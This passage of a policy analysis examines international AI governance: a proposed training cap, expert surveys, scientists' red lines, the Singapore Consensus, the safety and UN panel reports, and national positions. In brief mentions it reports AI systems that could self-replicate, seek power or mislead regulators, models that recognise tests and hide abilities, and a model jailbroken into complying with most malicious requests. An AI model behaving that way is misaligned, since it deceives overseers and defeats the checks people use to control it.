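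| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions agreed at a later date | Not rated | Not rated | High |

The high rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems too generous, because many incidents go unrecorded. A state that wanted the cap lifted could conceal incidents, and, as Finke notes, a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause them.

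Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. This arrangement would give researchers time to work out what "safe enough" means, but a state that expects to benefit from the expiry would have a reason to reject every proposal.

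A state could withdraw earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The notice might give signatories little protection from one another, because a state that already had the chips could finish a 90-day training run about seven months after announcing its withdrawal.

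A cap fixed for five years would also become less effective over time. Finke accepts that development would continue under it as algorithms and data improved. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a result that takes 32,000 chips at the start would take about 130 after five years. The organisation would therefore need the power to tighten the cap as well as relax it, and its inspectors would need a way to find as few as 130 chips.

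## Surveys, expert statements and international assessment reports

Negotiators setting or adjusting a cap on AI training could not read every trial, incident report and sensor study, so they would want to know what experts as a whole make of the evidence. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys, joint statements by invited experts, and long assessment reports for governments. The assessment reports deserve the most weight because their writers have to cite evidence and face reviewers, whereas survey respondents can guess.

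### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It had written to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of those it reached replied. Assuming science continued without disruption, respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 738 respondents to the group's 2022 survey had put the 50% date 13 years later, at 2060.

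Answers to the AI Impacts survey changed greatly with the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but that they could take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the future.

Respondents were also divided about the danger. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. In the earlier two-state example, racing was the better choice for a state that put the risk of disaster at 5% or 10%, while restraint could be better at 20%, so a government could find researchers to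 support either choice.

The people who did not reply are a much larger source of uncertainty than chance in drawing the sample. If all 2,778 respondents answered a yes-or-no question, the margin of error would be under two percentage points. But suppose that 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. They would make up only 6% of everyone AI Impacts reached, and nobody knows the views of the 85% who did not reply. In principle, the true share among everyone reached could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. It is unlikely to be near either extreme, because the organisers took steps to limit bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. However, they could compare groups only by traits they had on record, which did not include how worried people were.

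A Chinese official would also ask how many of the respondents work in China. Researchers at Chinese institutions publish often at the conferences AI Impacts used, so the group did not exclude them, but readers cannot tell from a pooled median whether they agree with American researchers. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected the same chance within 74 years. Many researchers with Chinese degrees work in the United States, so this is only a rough guide to opinion in China. Negotiators would learn more from a survey that reported answers by the country where respondents work.

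The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Every month the institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence strictly, as a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

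A standing panel makes it easier to track changes in opinion because the same people answer each time. But the institute chose the members, so their median answer describes the panel rather than the field. The spring survey also asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, which is of limited use to negotiators from other countries.

Experts' recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. Surveys are therefore good evidence that many researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they don't reliably indicate its likelihood or timing.

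### Red lines from the International Dialogues

Surveys record experts' separate opinions, while a joint statement requires experts to agree on wording they will all sign. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to write such statements. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in Britain in October 2023.

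At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

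That September, participants at a meeting in Venice called for emergency preparedness agreements between states and for independent research on verification. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

Distinguished scientists from both countries signed these statements, which weakens the claim that losing control of AI is a purely Western concern. But the organisers invited people who already cared about the subject, so the statements cannot show how many researchers agree. The red lines also lack the numerical thresholds a treaty would need. For example, the Beijing statement gives no way to decide whether the modest gain estimated in the laboratory trial would be "substantial".

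### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government asked experts to agree on what to study, holding meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. The second meeting produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which Bengio and colleagues list more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes also took part. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation.

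The 2025 document grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Several of its priorities would help negotiators directly:

- uplift studies, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
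- evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test, with secure access for independent testers
- clear red lines for models that can undermine human control, in a form that testers can apply
- ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and tests of whether someone could train it back in
- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

Experts who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on a list of priorities like this one. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% may both want another $2 million laboratory trial, because each expects it to prove the other wrong. An estimate of the risk is harder to agree on because it implies that somebody's models need limits and that somebody should pay for them. A list of priorities is also easier to sign when it has no budget, because the signatories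 don't have to choose between topics.

The contributors argue that countries share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. They say countries could agree on priorities and share much of what they learn at "little to no competitive cost". This seems right for work on resilience or incident reporting, but too optimistic for tests of frontier models, which can show a rival how far ahead or behind it is.

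The contributors also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Agreement on a research agenda would not provide those incentives.

### The International AI Safety Report

The assessment reports go further than the statements because they try to establish what the evidence supports. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the first, and Bengio has chaired the series from the start. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) based the second edition on evidence published before December 2025. They limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. They did this partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN panel.

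A team of more than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then went to three groups of reviewers:

1. An advisory panel with members nominated by governments and international organisations.
2. Senior advisers, among them Russell, Yao and Zhang.
3. Companies and civil society organisations.

The reviewers could not veto anything. The writers considered their comments and made the changes they thought appropriate. They make no policy recommendations.

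According to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The 29 countries included China but not the United States. The 18 organisations listed as industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none is from mainland China. Chinese scientists advised on the report, and the writing team included a member of Concordia AI, but Chinese developers do not seem to have reviewed it.

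The report deals with disagreement mainly by describing a range of possibilities. For progress up to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Each section also describes gaps in the evidence. The report acknowledges that its contributors differ on some points, and the chair takes final responsibility for the text.

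### The UN panel and its limits

The UN panel has a wider mandate and a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends candidates for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

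The Assembly appointed the panel's first members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* less than four months later. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and will be its first comprehensive one, according to the press release for the July report (United Nations, 2026).

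Governments can comment when the co-chairs brief the Assembly, up to twice a year, but they do not approve the panel's text, and the United Nations does not review or approve its findings. This protects the scientists. However, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues during the review of its digital agreement, due in 2027, so panel members who want it to continue have a reason to avoid offending too many governments.

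The members claim only a "broad consensus" and do not identify the findings that some of them disputed, so a diplomat cannot tell whether all 40 or only most of them support a particular sentence.

Their report analyses disagreement best when it discusses the economy. It cites a large survey of forecasts which found that experts who assume the same pace of AI progress still differ widely about economic growth. The main dispute is therefore about how labour markets will absorb AI, not how fast AI will advance. Readers can see from this what new evidence would help. The report contains no similar analysis for biological weapons or loss of control, where negotiators would need it most.

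The panel also may not study military AI. The June 2025 draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The July draft limited the panel's own activities to that domain, and the Assembly kept this wording.

The panel interprets the exclusion as covering the malicious use of biology and chemistry in the military domain, as well as autonomous weapons. Its members can therefore assess whether AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it might help an army do so. These terms probably made the panel easier for governments to accept. However, they also prevent it from telling rivals how dangerous AI would be in each other's hands, and that danger is one of their main reasons for racing.

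### What the two reports found

Both reports cover the dangers an agreement on AI security would have to address:

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. | AI can find serious flaws in widely used software. The outcome depends partly on how well defenders adopt it. |
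| Biological weapons | Developers could not rule out that some new models might help novices. It is hard to judge how far material barriers still stop people. | AI is lowering the expertise needed. The extent of the risk is poorly understood. |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas. | The risk grows as agents gain autonomy. No reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems. |
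| Safety tests | Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. | Methods for testing agents are underdeveloped, especially when several agents interact. |
| Stated gaps | Prevalence of AI-assisted crime; how far test results predict real-world risk | Extent of biological misuse; whether governance measures work in practice |

The reports agree closely that safety tests are weak, and joint exercises between institutes support this. They differ on cyberattacks partly because of their dates. The safety report's evidence ends before Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the UN panel could describe new models finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, the panel puts the success rate of 2026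 preview models at 83.1%, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

The UN panel's wording on biology seems too strong. The panel writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed for "developing and deploying bioengineered agents". But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the central tasks no more often than those without it. Bengio and colleagues' more cautious wording fits the evidence better, although their report does not settle the question either.

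Neither report gives a probability for any of these dangers or proposes a limit. Negotiators could use the reports to agree on which dangers to discuss, but not on how strict a rule should be.

The panel plans shorter briefs on pressing issues between its annual reports. Its examples include the environment, child safety, governance tools, space and financial markets. Cyberattacks and biological misuse are not among them, though the panel can choose other topics. A brief on how to test for either of these two dangers would be more useful to an agreement on AI security than another broad survey.

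### Comparison with the climate and radiation panels

Two older bodies give governments a larger role. Governments nominate many of the IPCC's authors, comment on drafts, and approve the summary of each major climate report line by line. In the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, member states appoint national delegations of scientists, who adopt the committee's reports by consensus.

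| Body | Who writes | Who has the final say | Usual time for an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists, chosen largely from government nominees | Governments, line by line for the summary | Five to seven years for a full cycle |
| UNSCEAR | National delegations of scientists, with outside experts | The delegations, by consensus | Often several years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team | The chair and writers | About a year |
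| UN panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | The 40 experts | Under four months for the first report, then yearly |

The IPCC's procedure gains the most acceptance, and government approval takes only a small part of the time. Governments spent two weeks on the summary of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, after its 234 authors had worked for about three years and answered some 78,000 review comments. An AI panel could therefore ask governments to approve a few pages and still finish sooner than the IPCC does, if it kept the rest of the process short. However, one government could delay or weaken a finding about its own companies.

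UNSCEAR is a closer match for the politics of AI. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all founding members, although their bomb tests were spreading the radiation the committee had to measure. Its first reports, in 1958 and 1962, gave both sides of the Cold War a common account of fallout before they banned atmospheric tests in 1963. The committee could do this because it studied how radiation affected people and did not study the weapons. States that will not let the AI panel examine military systems might still accept a study of how AI-assisted attacks harm hospitals or power grids.

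The committee's drawback is that it works slowly. It published its main study of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2014, three years after the event. Such a delay matters less for radiation, whose effects on the body do not change from year to year, than for AI. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend held, the length would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold in the ten months between the panel's first two reports, and between 35-fold and 512-fold over three years. The trend may not last, but a three-year study would probably describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

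The two AI reports were designed to be fast and independent, which makes them easier for governments to ignore. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asks the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This partly remedies the problem, because governments could use the consultations to endorse a few of the panel's findings, such as a definition of a dangerous capability, without gaining control over the report. Scientists would still need a way to object publicly if the diplomats misstated a finding.

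### Overlap and shared leadership

The two AI reports cover much of the same ground, which raises the question of why governments need both. One answer is that the UN panel was appointed by a body in which every country has a vote, and that it covers subjects such as jobs, languages and human rights, which matter more to many governments than frontier risks do. The United Nations gives a weaker answer in its FAQ, saying that the panel fills a gap by providing continuing assessments instead of "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That does little to distinguish the panel's work from the safety report, which has already appeared twice.

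Two reports would also be useful if each could catch the other's mistakes. Suppose each report had a 10% chance of containing a particular error. If the teams worked independently, both reports would contain it 1% of the time. If the same people and papers shaped both, the chance of a shared error could be close to 10%.

These reports are only partly independent of one another. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. All four convenors of the first International Dialogue are on the Singapore steering committee. The UN panel also cites the safety report when describing the evidence dilemma. A government that counted these four documents as separate confirmations of the same danger would overestimate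 the evidence.

In the panel's defence, its members come from 37 countries and elected Bengio themselves, and neither he nor Ressa can publish a report alone. Shared members can also help the two teams divide the work. But when the report came out, Ressa warned that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The panel promises in its report to avoid undue optimism or pessimism, and a sceptical government may find that harder to believe when a co-chair speaks so strongly. The panel could reduce this problem by choosing future co-chairs who lead no other assessment.

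### How the UN chose its experts

The Inquirer reports that an American representative criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Secretary-General Guterres replied that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own technology office had independently reviewed the candidates.

His reply answers only part of the complaint. The UN published its criteria and advertised the posts openly, but these steps do not explain why one expert was chosen over another. The three organisations that reviewed the candidates also provide staff for the panel's secretariat, so they are not entirely independent of it. The UN could publish short reasons for each appointment when the members' terms end in 2029.

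The panel has two American members, the same number as China, so a lack of American members does not fully explain the American objection. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomes the report as a common starting point based on evidence. It also draws attention to the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network foundation. Fudan does not speak for the Chinese government, but its response suggests that the report is easier to accept in Shanghai than in Washington. The United States also nominated nobody to the safety report's advisory panel, so producing two reports has not solved the problem of American acceptance.

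### Preprints, company data and haste

Both reports depend on studies that have not been through peer review. Of the first 50 entries in the United Nations panel's reference list, 13 are preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Another seven are documents or web pages from AI companies. The panel's account of Mythos Preview draws mainly on Anthropic, which built the model, and on Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

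Excluding sources that have not been peer-reviewed would make the reports more reliable but much less useful. Peer review can take longer than the time between two generations of models, and often only the developer has the data. The IPCC also accepts some material that has not been peer-reviewed, subject to its own checks. Mozilla's evidence is stronger than an ordinary company claim because its engineers had to confirm and fix the flaws in their own product.

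A better solution is to make the source of each important finding clear. The safety report puts an asterisk beside many references that come from AI companies, but the UN panel does not mark such references. The panel could sort its main findings into those that outsiders have reproduced, those that an outsider has checked once, and those supported only by a developer's claims. A rival government could then accept the first group without trusting an American company.

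Small mistakes in the UN report suggest that four months was too short for careful checking. It describes a "1,000% surge" in Firefox security fixes, but the figures it gives rise from between 20 and 30 a month to 423, an increase of more than 1,300%. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body gives roughly 60%, only for the United States, and measures from 1940.

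Neither mistake affects the main conclusions, but a government that disliked those conclusions could use them to dismiss the whole report. Critics did this in 2010, when they found that an IPCC report had wrongly predicted that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC tightened its review procedures afterwards. The UN panel could add a few weeks of outside review and a public list of corrections, and still publish every year.

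## Where states' priorities differ

Governments want different things from AI. The United States wants to keep its lead, China wants to close the gap, and many other countries mainly want affordable systems that work in their own languages. Better evidence could settle some of the resulting disputes, but others would remain even if every government accepted the same facts.

### What governments have signed and how they voted

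| Date | Decision | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating the UN panel and the Global Dialogue | Members adopted it without a vote |
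| February 2026 | General Assembly appointment of the panel's members | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China |

The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, while China, Russia and European allies of the United States voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The other 72 UN member states did not vote, so the lopsided result does not prove that all member states back the panel.

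The United States signed the New Delhi declaration the same month, which called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures. It seems willing to sign general statements about AI, and objects mainly to giving UN bodies a role. Because the declaration required so little, the number of states that signed it is poor evidence that they would accept a limit on AI.

Governments did not have to commit to anything at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, so the meeting reveals less about their positions than the vote does.

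### The United States

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes AI as a race the United States must win. The plan would cut regulation, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI systems to allies. It also asks government testers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and warns that AI could help malicious actors make dangerous pathogens. The administration therefore accepts that some risks are real, but prefers to manage them through American institutions and voluntary cooperation with companies.

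According to the plan, international bodies, including the UN, have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies have tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States before the February vote, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". At the New Delhi summit a week later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

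The best argument for this position is that international rules might slow American companies more than companies in countries where violations are easier to hide, because American companies face courts, journalists and opposition politicians at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But a Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify catching up, and if both governments reason this way, they will race.

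Trump's position shifted somewhat in November 2026. He announced that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same week, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants a deal with China that leaves out the UN.

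### China

Xi Jinping set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China holds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, supports a central role for the UN and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 the government added an action plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to base in Shanghai. The organisation would help developing countries gain access to AI and build their own expertise.

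China also objects to American limits on chip exports. Zeng and colleagues, writing for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, describe such controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation. They argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. This part of their report closely matches the government's position, though the report is not a government document.

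A UN-centred system would suit China's interests. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's concern about access to technology. Chinese companies also publish several of the leading open-weight models, so Chinese exports benefit when other countries favour open systems. These interests don't make China's position insincere, and the American preference for a small UN role suits the United States just as well.

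China regulates AI at home, with safety assessments and mandatory labels for AI-generated content, but it does not want to slow development. In September 2026, its foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The American government does not want to slow development either, so neither government is likely to propose a cap on training.

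The United States and China have also supported each other's proposals at the UN when doing so required little of them. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity, both without a vote.

### Europe, India and Russia

The European Union relies more than the United States on binding law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but not to military or national security uses. European developers fear that strict rules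 at home will put them at a disadvantage, which a similar international rule would reduce.

Britain has no comparable law and depends on companies' cooperation with its AI Security Institute. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, but for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

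In its governance guidelines of November 2025, India adopted the principle "innovation over restraint" and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. As host of the New Delhi summit, it prioritized wider access to AI. Companies at the summit voluntarily committed to measures including better testing in more languages. Such testing would help countries where a safeguard that works in English may fail.

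Other developing countries have similar concerns. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, warns that where institutions and skills are lacking, AI can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. Fudan University argues that countries need their own computing power, data and testing facilities to influence AI, and that donors should pay for projects and share ownership of them.

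These countries would lose little directly from a cap on frontier training, because few of them could reach it. Restrictions on open-weight models would hurt them more, since these are the models they can run and adapt without depending on a foreign company. They may also object to an agreement that lets a few countries keep the most advanced systems permanently. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. India could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that gave the United States and China a separate status.

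Russia's national AI strategy, revised in February 2024, stresses technological independence. President Vladimir Putin has argued that Western AI models reflect Western values and that foreign dominance of the technology in Russia would be dangerous. Russia voted for the UN panel, which has one Russian member. In July 2025, it joined India, China and the other BRICS countries in calling for the UN to lead on AI governance.

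Russia's support for the UN does not extend to limits on military AI. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia may therefore have found the panel easier to accept because it excludes military AI. KJZZ reports that when Putin, Trump and Xi met together for the first time in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

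### The dialogue between the United States and China

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The American delegation hoped to discuss runaway AI, but according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates dismissed this danger as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

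The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm about the model had led both sides to consider an emergency channel.

Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. The Chinese statement announced the same measures but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The two governments agreed despite the different names, but they will need a more precise definition when they decide which systems the channel covers.

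The talks are part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They are therefore led by senior officials who already know each other, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, but a tariff dispute could interrupt discussions about cyberattacks. Separate meetings between technical staff would reduce that risk.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the planned US-China channel for AI incidents or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical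 or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Under Chan's trigger, an agent that entered a government portal and read files without causing serious harm would not prompt an alert. Under Triolo's it would, but the channel might carry so many minor cases that officials stopped treating alerts as urgent. Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot share information it has not received.

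Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue for a future agreement, because Chinese and Western testers do not yet have a common method.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The governments would still have to define a major military action and decide how much human involvement is enough, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved but may not have thought about the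 decision.

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published any results from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Export controls as an obstacle

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule, which took effect on the day the leaders met.

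American controls on chip exports give Chinese officials a reason to distrust other American proposals. If the United States limits China's access to chips to stay ahead, a cap on AI training could look like another way to keep China behind. A cap at the current frontier would also favor the leading country, which would already have its most powerful models, while the other would have to stop before it caught up.

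Export controls also complicate verification. The American action plan proposes using chips' location features to keep advanced chips away from countries of concern. Inspectors could use similar features to confirm that a country was keeping its chips at declared sites. But Chinese regulators distrust such features. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain possible tracking features and "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having installed any.

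Research on whether the controls work may not resolve the dispute. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is many years behind, while Trump has warned that China will make its own chips if American companies do not sell to it. Better data could show which view is more accurate. But evidence that the controls worked would give the United States a stronger reason to keep them and China a stronger reason to object. Evidence that they failed would make the dispute easier to resolve, since the United States would lose less by giving them up in exchange for something else.

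In principle, the United States could relax some controls on chips if China accepted inspections of the data centres that received them. However, Bessent and Trump both want to restrict China to older chips, so neither seems ready to offer this trade.

### Disagreements about facts

Research can narrow disputes between governments when they disagree about the size of a danger or the strength of a safeguard. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

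If the Chinese government doubted this result, it could check it, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. A Chinese institute could run the same requests and compare its transcripts with the American ones. If the institutes agreed that the safeguard was weak, any remaining dispute between their governments would be about how much harm this would cause.

The same evaluation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. More testing would not settle this point in the same way, because the two governments disagree about which statements on subjects such as Taiwan are misleading. Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so an American tester may mark an answer as a failure when Chinese law requires it. Testers who want both governments to accept their results should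 therefore report security findings separately from judgements about political content.

### Disagreements about interests

States can also accept the same facts but make different choices because they have different things to gain. In the earlier two-state example, suppose both governments put the risk of disaster from racing at 20%. A state that would gain 5 by racing alone should hold back if it trusts its rival enough. A state that would gain 15 should race even if it is certain its rival will hold back, because it would lose 5 on average by racing and 10 by holding back.

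The second state already understands the evidence, so explaining it again would not help. Research could still change its decision by showing that the risk was above 25%. Otherwise, other states would have to change its incentives, for example by excluding it from trade in chips if it raced or sharing the benefits of AI with it if it did not.

Military advantage is the hardest interest to bargain over. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. Suppose a study showed that officers made fewer mistakes when they had ten minutes to check a machine's advice. Neither side would want to adopt the delay alone, because the other could strike first. Both could learn from the study what they would gain from a mutual rule, but they would still need a way to trust each other to follow it.

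### Disagreements about values

Values matter even for safeguards against terrorism. One way to stop people from using AI to plan an attack is to monitor their conversations and report suspicious users to the police. UN News reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Even a monitoring system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them each week would flag more than 10,000 innocent people.

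Researchers can measure the error rate of an AI system that searches conversations for terrorists, estimate how many attacks it would prevent and find ways to improve it, but they cannot determine how many innocent people's conversations the police should be allowed to read for each attack prevented. Governments also differ on what counts as a suspicious conversation, and the same system could also be used to find dissidents. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI that other governments permit, including certain kinds of social scoring and facial recognition.

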